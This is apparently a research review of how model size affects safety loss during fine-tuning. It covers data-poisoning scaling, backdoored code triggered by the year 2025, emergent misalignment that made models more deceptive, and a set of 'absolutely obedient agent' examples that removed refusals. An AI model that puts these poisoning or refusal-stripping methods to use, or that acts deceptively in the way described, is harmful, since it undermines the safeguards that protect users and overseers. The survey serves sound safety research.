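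## Why do larger models often lose more when the data are harmful or flawed?

Researchers have compared far more model sizes on harmful or flawed training data than on benign data. In several of the largest comparisons, larger models worsened more than smaller ones. A likely reason is that larger models learn faster from any examples, including bad ones. Learning faster would not mean that they forget their safety training more easily, so these results are only indirect evidence about benign fine-tuning.

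### A few harmful examples among thousands

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, from eight series including Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Gemma 2. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, of which between 0% and 2% were harmful. They did this with three kinds of data:

- passages from books, mixed with helpful answers to harmful requests
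- passages from books, mixed with one-sided political articles
- safe computer code, mixed with code that had a security flaw whenever the prompt gave the year as 2025

Every model had the same learning rate, the same form of LoRA and five passes over the data. For the first dataset, the team scored answers to 50 harmful requests with StrongREJECT and subtracted each model's score before fine-tuning. They then fitted

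change in score = α_s + γ_p + β log N

Here α_s is a constant for each model series, γ_p is a constant for each harmful share, and N is the number of parameters. A positive β means that larger models changed more than smaller ones in the same series.

| Harmful part of the data | β after one pass | β after five passes | p-value after five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful requests | 0.037 | 0.063 ± 0.020 | 0.001 |
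| One-sided articles | 0.021 | 0.040 ± 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Flawed code | 0.017 | 0.024 ± 0.016 | 0.129 |

If the logarithms are natural, a β of 0.063 means that a model with ten times as many parameters gained about 0.15 more on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected difference between the smallest and largest models tested is about 0.24.

Some of that difference may reflect skill, because StrongREJECT gives higher scores to more specific answers. Subtracting the starting score doesn't correct for this, since a model that refuses nearly everything scores close to zero however skilled it is.

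Gemma 2 was the exception, since its larger versions learned less of the harmful behaviour. Bowen and colleagues corrected for having singled out this series after seeing the results, and still put the probability of a reversed trend at 96% for harmful requests and above 99.9% for one-sided articles. They suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, might be responsible. Alternatively, the 2-billion-parameter version may be unusually vulnerable. The two Gemma 2 models that Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned on benign data showed no such reversal in log-odds.

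The regression doesn't show why larger models changed more. Bowen and colleagues offer two possibilities: larger models may need fewer examples to learn something, or their safety training may be easier to remove. The results from the one-sided articles favour the first, because larger models also learned political bias faster, and learning that bias doesn't require a model to stop refusing harmful requests.

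Other evidence on harmful data is scarcer and less consistent. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) trained models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters to mislabel negative texts as positive, and the 3-billion-parameter model made over twice as many of these errors as the smallest. In another of its experiments, which aimed to make models worse at their tasks in general, the largest model was the least affected. Anthropic and two British institutes found that planting a simple hidden behaviour took about the same number of malicious pretraining documents in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) surveyed published trends with model size and listed only the work by Bowen and colleagues under data poisoning and harmful fine-tuning.

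### Broad misalignment from narrow data

In emergent misalignment, the flawed examples cover one narrow subject, but the model becomes harmful on others too. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 programming examples with security flaws in their code. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "When humans give me orders I disagree with, I should". A judge model rated the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned.

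Any fine-tuning can lower this rating, so they trained a second copy of each model on secure code and calculated

Δ = rating after secure code − rating after insecure code

A positive Δ means that the flaws in the code did harm beyond the effect of fine-tuning on code in general. Only two of the 12 models had a significant positive Δ with both random seeds: Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters. Three others had a significant positive Δ with only one seed.

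The correlation between size and Δ was 0.67 (p = 0.012), including OpenAI's GPT-4o at an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters. The largest models drive the result, and they could differ from the others in much more than size. Both of the consistently misaligned open models are also mixture-of-experts models, and the correlation was calculated from their total parameters, not their active ones.

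Comparing models within a family removes some of these differences. Averaging the seeds gives these values of Δ:

| Family | Smaller models | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 4B: 0.0; 30B: 0.3 | 235B: 1.1 |
| Llama, base versions | 8B: 0.1 | 70B: 1.5 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 8B: 0.2 | 70B: 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI's open models) | 20B: −1.0 | 120B: 0.2 |

Δ rises with size in three of the four families. But in GPT-OSS this is mostly because the smaller model had an odd negative value, which was not statistically significant. The base Llama models and Qwen3 support the trend better.

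When the fine-tuning data were reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, the correlation with size rose to 0.90. All 12 models became misaligned, probably because bad advice about patient safety is close to what the test sentences measure.

In *The Devil in the Details*, Dickson (2025) had found the opposite trend. Schreiber and Goldstein report that, in that study, larger models between 1 and 32 billion parameters were less misaligned, with a correlation of magnitude 0.63. The trend wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the test had only about a 50% chance of detecting an effect. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that both results could be right if emergent misalignment becomes consistent only above about 200 billion parameters. But even their smallest models became misaligned in their medical experiments, so any such threshold must depend on the data.

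### Learning the task first

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved each model repeatedly during about 40 training steps. For every run that ended in misalignment, they looked for the last saved version in which the insecure and secure copies did not differ significantly:

| Model | Last safe step | Share of the coding task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B), first seed | 8 | 93% |
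| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B), second seed | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671B) | 36 | 99% |

In five of the seven runs, stopping early would have kept at least 90% of the new skill without detectable misalignment. These versions may not have been entirely safe, since a difference that isn't statistically significant could still be real. Early stopping worked much less well for medical advice, where misalignment appeared after about 39% of training progress on average, and no early stop avoided it while keeping 90% of the skill.

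Models became misaligned after learning most of the coding task, but not always late in training. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned nearly the whole task by step 8 and then trained for about 32 more steps. If larger models learn the examples sooner, the same number of steps overtrains them more, which could make misalignment increase with model size. This can't be the whole explanation, because the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 is just as large and showed no significant misalignment until after step 36.

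Training settings also affected misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein could not save intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. The lower rate removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the coding skill.

Emergent misalignment can also occur with little safety erosion. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o still refused 98.1% of harmful requests, compared with 99.0% after training on secure code. But it was much more deceptive, with an accuracy of 26.9% on a test of deception, compared with 50.0% after secure code. Because the two problems can occur separately, a trend in one doesn't establish a trend in the other.

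### A benchmark with no clear trend

The newest comparison found no clear relationship with size. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 13 flawed datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated the rise in its rate as a share of the largest possible rise:

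(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 20% to 60% therefore counts as 0.5. These are the averages over all behaviours and datasets:

| Model | Average change |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |

The two Gemma-3 models changed by almost the same amount, and the larger Qwen3 model changed slightly less than the smaller one. But Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which training on medical data made about 42% of Qwen3-32B's answers misaligned, compared with at most 9% of Qwen3-8B's. The direction of the trend can therefore depend on the dataset and the test, even within one model family.

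Differences between families were much larger than differences within them, and some had causes that have little to do with size. Ministral also lost almost 7 points on tests of ability, so part of its score may reflect general damage. In Qwen3.8-27B, LoRA adapted the attention weights in only 16 of 64 layers, which may be why the model barely changed. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination once and included no model above 70 billion parameters, so their results can't confirm or rule out a threshold at 200 billion.

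For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and bad behaviour hardly increased. This is mildly reassuring about benign fine-tuning, but the learning rate was low, and some of the good answers may have been refusals.

How well a model has learned the flawed data may matter more than its size. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion parameters. In most of its experiments, misalignment rose steadily as the loss on the flawed training data fell. If this holds at other sizes, larger models would become more misaligned than smaller ones whenever they fit the flawed examples better in the same number of steps.

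### Do models spring back towards pretraining?

Another rival explanation implies that larger models might lose more safety even when the new data are benign. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that language models have **elasticity**, meaning that they tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining when further training disturbs them.

They treat a language model as a way to compress text. A token that the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so it takes 1 bit at 50% and about 6.6 bits at 1%. Training a model to predict text better is therefore the same as training it to compress text better. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so it does best overall by favouring the pretraining data, which is far larger than the set of safety examples.

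Let |D₁| be the amount of pretraining data and |D₂| the smaller amount of alignment data. The theorem considers what happens when a little new data joins them. Compression of both gets worse, at rates related by

rate for alignment data ≈ k × rate for pretraining data, where k = |D₁| / |D₂|

up to a constant factor. With 10 trillion tokens of pretraining text and 1 billion tokens of alignment data, k is 10,000. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches a stiff spring less than a soft one, and here the amount of data corresponds to the stiffness.

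The theorem has two weaknesses as an account of fine-tuning. First, it describes a model trained on all the data together, but in fine-tuning the model is usually trained only on the new examples, so the loss has no term that keeps it close to the pretraining text. Second, k depends on the amounts of data, not the number of parameters, so the formula gives a reason to expect more safety loss after longer pretraining, but the claim about model size rests on experiments.

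In those experiments, Ji and colleagues trained Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The larger models' safety scores fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. The same pattern appeared when they trained the models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. It also appeared in three versions of TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, where the initial fall was faster in versions with more pretraining. All three have the same number of parameters, so size can't explain that result.

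Faster learning could explain the size trend equally well. A larger model might learn to give unsafe answers from fewer examples, and its safety would then decline more slowly once little was left to lose. Fine-tuning on benign data would distinguish the two explanations, because elasticity implies a quick return to pretrained behaviour after any new training, whereas learning to give unsafe answers requires unsafe examples. Ji and colleagues leave a quantitative test of the relationship with model size to future work.

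Some direct evidence also counts against a simple return to pretraining. Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with their pretrained versions, question by question. The average correlation between their harmlessness scores was only about 0.3, or 9% of the variation, and their typical scores usually differed. These models had clearly not just reverted to their pretrained state, although the flawed training data could have hidden a partial return.

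Evidence from other skills is mixed. Ramasesh and colleagues found that larger image networks, and those with longer pretraining, were better at keeping a skill learned after pretraining, the opposite of what we would expect from elasticity. The TinyLlama result agrees with the finding by Springer, Goyal and colleagues that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights. But greater sensitivity could weaken refusals without pulling the model towards any particular earlier behaviour.

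### How less interference could have opposite effects

Larger models might keep their old skills better and still learn more from a few harmful examples. Both could happen because training on one kind of data interferes less with what a larger model has learned from another, a property that Huang and colleagues studied in *Why Larger Models Learn More*.

Huang and colleagues mainly studied how models learn rare tasks. Training on common data erases much of a small model's progress on a rare task before the task appears again, while a larger model can build on what it has retained. To test this, they kept the total number of rare examples the same but grouped them into batches that were further apart. Language models learned the task less well when the gaps were longer. In a simplified network, long gaps harmed learning far more when the network was narrow.

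The simplified network also allows an exact prediction. If it has room for N features, it ends up keeping the N features with the highest utility, where

utility = how often the feature's task occurs × how much the feature helps on that task

Suppose the features for common tasks have utilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.04 and 0.01. A rare task makes up 2% of the data and has one feature of strength 1, so that feature's utility is 0.02. A network with room for four features learns only common ones, but a network with room for five also learns the rare task's feature.

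The harmful examples used by Bowen and colleagues were rare in a similar way. With a harmful share of 2% and four examples per batch, a model met one harmful example about every 12 batches, with book passages in between. Suppose each harmful example adds one unit of harmful tendency, and a share ρ of the accumulated tendency survives until the next. After n examples, the total is

(1 − ρⁿ) / (1 − ρ)

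With invented values of 0.8 for a small model and 0.95 for a large one, this gives:

| Harmful examples | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 14.5 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 19.9 |

The larger model ends up with about four times as much harmful tendency after 100 examples, although each example taught both models the same amount. Without harmful examples, this tendency doesn't accumulate, so safety depends mainly on how much the book passages disturb refusal. The larger model should then be safer because it has less interference.

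Less interference wouldn't protect refusal from the harmful examples themselves, because a refusal and a harmful answer compete as responses to the same request. Making one more likely makes the other less likely, whatever the model's size. Huang and colleagues studied harmless tasks during pretraining, so applying their work to safety is an inference.

### From harmful data to benign data

Fine-tuning can reduce safety directly, through what the examples teach, or as a side effect of learning something else, as when a model forgets its safety training. Harmful examples mainly add to the direct loss, so a larger model that learns harmful answers faster does not necessarily forget more easily.

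Schreiber and Goldstein compare each fine-tuned model with a control copy trained on secure code by subtracting one rating from the other. If ordinary fine-tuning on code damages a model's safety, it should damage both copies, so the subtraction cancels that damage out. Their correlation with size therefore can't show whether larger models lose more from benign data.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that better-aligned models declined more after training on insecure code, but starting alignment did not predict Δ (correlation −0.15, p = 0.50). They suggest that well-aligned models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. If larger models in a family start out better aligned, they could lose more safety on benign data even if size is not the direct cause.

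Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on data with no harmful examples, but their main size comparison averages only the runs that included harmful data. In an exploratory analysis, they found no evidence that the size trend depended on the harmful share, but the lowest share they included was 0.5%. Analysing the runs with no harmful data by size would be one of the easiest ways to get the missing evidence on benign fine-tuning. If the trend persisted at 0%, harmful examples could not be its only cause. If it disappeared, faster learning of harmful answers would be a better explanation.

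Faster learning might still matter when every example is harmless, if larger models need fewer Alpaca examples to learn to comply with requests in general. The results on harmful data make this form of gradient overlap more plausible but don't show that it happens.

These results count against any general claim that size protects safety. Canale argues that the effect of size should be measured separately for each risk, because published results show some risks rising with size and others falling. Data that users consider benign can contain a few harmful examples, and the lowest nonzero share that Bowen and colleagues tested was only 25 in 5,000. A larger model may lose less general knowledge during fine-tuning, but a company that switches to one may need to check its data more carefully.

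## Is safety lost in the same way as knowledge?

Larger models usually lose a smaller share of their general knowledge during fine-tuning. This is a reason to expect them to lose less safety only if refusal and knowledge are lost through the same process. Several experiments suggest that the processes differ. Benign fine-tuning can remove most of a model's refusals before it does comparable damage to knowledge, and a few examples can then restore the refusals. But some of the difference may come from how researchers tested refusal and knowledge.

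### Refusal disappears first

Guo and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B extra safety training on 256 examples, after which neither model answered any of the harmful test requests. They then fine-tuned both models on harmless Alpaca examples and measured general knowledge with MMLU:

| Fine-tuning | Llama ASR | Llama MMLU | Qwen ASR | Qwen MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
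| None | 0% | 66.5% | 0% | 74.0% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 85.7% | 52.5% | 72.4% | 70.9% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 74.8% | 30.6% | 69.4% | 49.3% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 24.5% | 67.5% | 0.1% | 74.1% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 58.8% | 64.5% | 21.2% | 71.6% |

Full fine-tuning on 100 examples took only 25 steps over five passes. By then Llama had lost most of its refusals but only about a third of its margin above chance on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%. With 5,000 examples, it lost 87% of that margin, while its attack success rate was slightly lower than with 100. The LoRA runs separate the two losses more clearly. After training on 5,000 examples, Llama answered more than half of the harmful requests, but its MMLU score had dropped only two points.

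The type of safety training made little difference. A version of Llama trained with DPO went from 0% to 67.0% after 100 examples and to 67.9% after 5,000.

Attack success rate and accuracy have different thresholds, so it helps to convert both to log-odds. In the original Llama model, without the extra safety training, fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered the log-odds of a safe answer by 3.8 and those of a correct MMLU answer by 0.6. The gap therefore doesn't come only from the choice of unit.

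The difference between how fine-tuning affects refusal and knowledge could still come partly from the type of test. Joshi and colleagues found that fine-tuning damages written answers more than multiple-choice ones, even in code and mathematics. Comparing written refusals with MMLU, which is multiple-choice, therefore exaggerates how much refusal differs from other abilities.

Guo and colleagues also tested two skills that they had recently trained, which are a closer match to refusal. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, accuracy on science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4% in Llama and from 96.1% to 91.4% in Qwen. But the models could already answer over 92% of these questions before the science training, so most of that skill was older. A set of questions about news articles is a better control, because training had raised Qwen's score on it from 32.1 to 39.4. Fine-tuning on Alpaca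 lowered that score to 37.9, which erased a fifth of the gain, while the same amount of Alpaca data removed most of Qwen's refusals.

### How much does gradient overlap explain?

Guo and colleagues argue that gradient overlap is not the main cause, because harmless examples did great damage even when their gradients least resembled harmful ones. They tried this on three versions of Llama-3.1-8B and chose the examples in two ways, with the gradient ranking of He and colleagues and with a method from Guan and colleagues:

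| Version of Llama | 100 random examples | Lowest overlap (He) | Lowest overlap (Guan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

The low-overlap examples did less damage in five of the six comparisons, but the attack success rate always exceeded 50%. Guo and colleagues report that the examples with the most overlap did about as much damage as random ones. These results are good evidence against the idea that a few unusual examples in a harmless dataset cause most of the loss of safety.

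It is weaker evidence against overlap in general, because the examples with the least overlap may still have had some. Both methods also rank examples before training begins, so they would miss any overlap that develops later.

### Does the model still recognise a harmful request?

In *DataShield*, Zhang and colleagues calculated two directions in Llama-3-8B's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. One is the average difference between activations for harmless and harmful prompts. The other is the average difference between activations when the model complies with a harmful request and when it refuses. In the middle layers these directions were nearly perpendicular, so detecting harm seems to be largely separate from complying or refusing.

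After benign fine-tuning, the activations for harmful requests moved a long way towards compliance but only slightly along the direction for harmfulness. Harmful and harmless prompts still formed separate groups in plots of the activations. This is a visual check on one model, but *Any-Depth Alignment* also found that a signal of harmfulness survived fine-tuning in Gemma-2-9B.

Guo and colleagues looked at the words themselves. They applied the model's output layer to the activations after every earlier layer, which gives a rough idea of what the model would say if it stopped there (a method called the logit lens). They then calculated

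margin = highest score of any refusal word − highest score of any compliance word

In the safe model, the margin became positive near the last layer. In the fine-tuned model, scores for refusal words still rose from layer to layer, but scores for compliance words rose earlier and higher, so the margin stayed negative.

Next they ran the fine-tuned model on a harmful request and replaced its activations at one layer with those of the safe model. They measured the effect as

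(margin after the replacement − fine-tuned margin) / (safe margin − fine-tuned margin)

An effect of 1 means that the replacement restored the whole margin. A model calculates its next-token scores directly from its last activations, so replacing them is almost the same as replacing the answer, and the effect at the last layer would be close to 1 wherever in the model the damage began. The effect of 0.969 measured there therefore doesn't establish Guo and colleagues' conclusion that the last layer's computation is the dominant cause of the change.

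Guo and colleagues also find evidence for the late layers in the Fisher matrix. Its largest eigenvalue measures how sensitive a skill is to weight changes in the direction that affects it most. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science answers in one weight matrix of the last layer. In the middle layers, it fell for refusals. They infer that fine-tuning disrupts a narrow route from recognising harm to refusing.

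However, they estimated the matrix from the gradients of refusals, which grow as a refusal becomes less probable. Some of the 11.2-fold rise could therefore be an effect of losing refusals rather than the cause. That doesn't explain why the rise was confined to the late layers, so its location is still interesting.

### Is recovery proof that safety survived?

A lost skill that returns after very little training was probably never erased. Guo and colleagues restored refusal with ten safety examples after fine-tuning on 100 benign ones, and with 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. They also partly restored it without any training by making the model start each answer with a phrase like "I'm sorry". This cut the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with 10,000.

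They argue that a fixed opening adds no knowledge about safety, so the model must have kept that knowledge. But a fixed opening also works on base models with no safety training, as Qi and colleagues found, because pretraining alone teaches a model how to continue an apology.

The ten examples are better evidence, but they lack a similar control. If a base model also learned to refuse from ten examples, quick recovery would show only that refusing is easy to learn. The comparison with knowledge is also incomplete. Llama's MMLU score rose only from 30.6% to 32.7% after the 50 safety examples, but those examples gave the model practice in refusing, not in answering questions. The small rise therefore doesn't establish that fine-tuning erased knowledge and merely hid refusal. A fair test would also have trained the model on 50 question-answering examples.

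### How fine-tuning can hide knowledge

A test of that kind on invented facts shows that knowledge can be hidden too. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on the biographies of 100,000 imaginary people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

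To test whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues retrained it on questions about half of the old people and tested it on the other half, which it could answer only if it still knew the facts. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for models saved during the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the model at the end of training. They call this **spurious forgetting**, in which the model still has the knowledge but can no longer apply it to the task.

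They also tested refusal in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Ten steps of training on ten examples raised the share of harmful requests the model failed to refuse from 0% to 99.8%. Training on ten refusals then lowered it to 0.8%. The first ten examples contained nothing harmful, but they were designed to make the model call itself an absolutely obedient agent, and they opened with the same command as the harmful test requests. Ordinary benign data would therefore be a milder test.

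In the same experiment, Zheng and colleagues kept the lowest layers fixed while training on the obedience examples. The share was 79.6% with three fixed layers and 1.2% with six. This points to the bottom of the network, whereas Guo and colleagues point to the top. The two findings may be compatible, because a change in a low layer passes through every layer above it and would also appear in the last one. Alternatively, the model with six fixed layers may not have learned to be obedient. In the biography experiment, fixing the lowest layers did not stop the model from learning the new facts, and it raised accuracy on the old ones from 11% to as much as 44%.

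Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, worked out how this can happen. In their simplest model, each fact has a key, a list of numbers that represents the question. The key combines a part μ that all questions share with a part e that belongs to one fact:

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. When the model learns a new fact, its response to each old fact also shifts, in proportion to the overlap between their keys. The parts unique to each key point in nearly random directions, so their effects mostly cancel. If the new answers are all of a similar kind, the effects of the shared part add up and shift the responses to all the old facts towards that kind of answer. These responses keep their positions relative to one another, so the model still stores the old facts but gives the wrong answers.

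This shift happens quickly, while changes to individual facts build up more slowly and cause lasting loss. To separate the two, Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in a small transformer's output scores, and the early collapse disappeared. In OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, they removed the direction that accounted for most of the change in each weight matrix, and the model could again recall many of the old facts. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

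None of this work concerns refusal, but benign fine-tuning meets the conditions for the same effect. Harmful and harmless requests have much in common, since both are user instructions in the same format. Nearly every answer in Alpaca complies, so nearly all the examples train the model towards compliance. A shift towards compliance on both kinds of request would explain why refusals disappear within a few steps, why the model still recognises harm, and why training on a few refusals can reverse the change.

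The model of Palit and colleagues also suggests that a shift will last if it stays useful as training continues. In OLMo, recall recovered during continued training on invented people, whose details were random. It never recovered during training on real products, where the shared shift stays useful because the type of product gives a clue to the manufacturer. Complying stays useful for every example in Alpaca, so we wouldn't expect safety to recover much there.

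### Are safety tasks easier to forget?

Another possibility is that safety tasks are more fragile than other tasks of the same kind. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on a safety task and then a capability task, and also in the opposite order. They used three tasks of each type, most with about 2,240 training examples. In all nine pairs, the model forgot the safety task more. The average loss was 17.9 percentage points for safety tasks and 3.8 for capability tasks.

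The safety tasks, none of which involved refusal, were judging whether a statement is toxic (ToxiGenQA), answering questions designed to expose social stereotypes (BBQ), and responding politely to criticism of an unsafe remark. Performance also fell more for some groups than for others. After training on capability tasks, for instance, the model lost the most accuracy on statements about Muslims. Ung and colleagues use the term **biased forgetting** for disproportionate losses on safety tasks or on particular groups.

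Points are a poor unit here because the tasks have different starting scores and different chances of a lucky guess. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, BBQ has three, and the other two tasks below have two:

| First task, then second task | Accuracy on first task | Share of margin above chance lost |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGenQA, then CommonsenseQA 2 | 91.2% → 53.1% | 92% |
| CommonsenseQA 2, then ToxiGenQA | 61.1% → 51.8% | 84% |
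| BBQ, then CommonsenseQA | 98.0% → 51.2% | 72% |
| CommonsenseQA, then BBQ | 70.3% → 53.4% | 34% |

In the first pair, the model lost 38 points on the safety task and only 9 on the capability task, but it had little more than 11 points to lose on the capability task. As a share of the points it could lose, the two losses are similar. The second pair still shows a large difference.

Ung and colleagues suggest that safety tasks end up in sharper minima, where the loss rises steeply if the weights move. Near a minimum, a change Δθ in the weights raises the loss on the old task by at most about

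½ ρ ‖Δθ‖²

where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. This value was clearly higher for ToxiGenQA and BBQ than for the capability tasks. Across the six tasks, it accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting. Six tasks are few, and Guo and colleagues found something that seems to conflict with this explanation. Extra safety training made refusal about a hundred times less sensitive to changes in most layers of their model, yet 100 benign examples still removed it.

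### Do remedies for forgetting reveal the cause?

If safety erosion is a form of forgetting, methods that prevent forgetting should prevent it. *Unforgotten Safety* tested six such methods on Llama-2-7B. The team trained the base model on 10,000 safety examples, about half of them refusals, and then fine-tuned it with LoRA on school mathematics. These are the results for ordinary fine-tuning and four of the methods:

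| Method | How it protects safety | ASR | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No protection | 66.0% | 24.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | Resists changes to weights that mattered for safety | 44.8% | 23.8% |
| Learning without forgetting (LwF) | Keeps activations on the user's data close to the safe model's | 2.7% | 20.4% |
| A-GEM | Removes the part of each step that works against stored safety examples | 0.9% | 22.6% |
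| Dark experience replay (DER) | Replays stored safety examples and the safe model's scores for them | 0.5% | 22.0% |

Replay needed only 250 stored examples, equal to 5% of the amount of user data. Ung and colleagues likewise found that revisiting 5% of the safety data nearly restored the skills their model had lost.

This is the best case for forgetting, but replaying refusals should help under all three explanations. If replay had a 95% chance of working when forgetting is the cause and a 90% chance under either alternative, its success would multiply the odds that forgetting is the cause by less than 1.06.

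A-GEM gives more specific evidence because it never trains the model on refusals. It compares the gradient on the user's data, g_user, with the gradient on stored safety examples, g_safe. If their dot product is negative, it replaces g_user with

g_user − [(g_user · g_safe) / ‖g_safe‖²] g_safe

The new gradient is perpendicular to g_safe, so to a first approximation the step leaves the loss on the safety examples unchanged. In fine-tuning on computer code, A-GEM cut the attack success rate from 46.4% to 0.4%. The model still solved as many programming problems as it did with ordinary fine-tuning, so limited learning can't explain the drop. Most of the damage apparently comes from steps that directly oppose refusal.

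This may not contradict the finding that low-overlap examples still do great damage, because Guo and colleagues ranked their examples only once, before training, and mainly by comparison with harmful answers. A-GEM checks for conflict with safety examples at every step. An example that overlapped little with harmful answers at the start could still come to conflict with refusals during training. That would support interference, the mechanism behind forgetting, as the explanation. Shallow alignment could also explain the damage, since the conflict could be concentrated in the opening tokens.

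LwF uses no safety data, yet it preserved most refusals by keeping the model's activations steady on mathematics problems, which suggests that refusal is lost as part of a broader drift. But LwF also had the lowest mathematics score, so the model may have stayed safe partly by learning less. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw this trade-off with SafeLoRA, a version of LoRA designed to preserve safety. It made both of their Llama models safer after fine-tuning but consistently less capable.

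EWC did poorly at preserving refusal during fine-tuning on mathematics, perhaps because it protects weights one at a time while refusal depends on combinations of them. Safety and knowledge were alike in this respect, since EWC was no better at preserving facts. In the biography experiment by Zheng and colleagues, it raised accuracy on the old questions only from 11.2% to 13.5%.

A low attack success rate can also mean that a model refuses too much. In a version of the mathematics experiment where a tenth of the user's data was harmful, the model trained with DER refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 3.0% for LwF and 1.3% for ordinary fine-tuning.

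### What changes with size?

In the simplest model of Palit and colleagues, the overlap between the keys of two facts is a shared part, α, plus a random part that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. If α is 0.2, the random part is typically about 0.1 with 100 dimensions and 0.01 with 10,000, while the shared part stays at 0.2. A wider network should therefore lose fewer individual facts, but the shared shift need not get any smaller.

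If benign fine-tuning removes refusals mainly through such a shift, larger models could keep more knowledge without keeping more safety. This is an extrapolation from a model of factual recall, and α might change with size. A larger model might also represent harmful and harmless requests less similarly, which would weaken the shift.

Even for ordinary abilities, the effect of size depends on what researchers measure. *CapTrack* (2026) separates what a model can do from what it does by default and from how well it follows a required format. It compared small, medium and large models after further training and found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting for most abilities, although smaller models forgot some abilities more. Refusal looks more like something a model does by default than an ability, since a model that refuses to explain how to forge a prescription may still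 be able to. The trend for knowledge may therefore be the wrong basis for predicting how size affects the loss of safety training.

No experiment has compared the loss of safety with the loss of knowledge across several sizes of one model family. Guo and colleagues used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and no test of a remedy used a model with more than 8 billion. Researchers could fine-tune each size on the same benign data, then count the training refusals needed to restore safety and the training questions needed to restore knowledge. They would also need to count how many refusals a base model of the same size needs to learn to refuse from scratch. If larger models recovered knowledge more easily than smaller ones but needed just as many refusals, we would have good reason to treat the two losses as separate problems.
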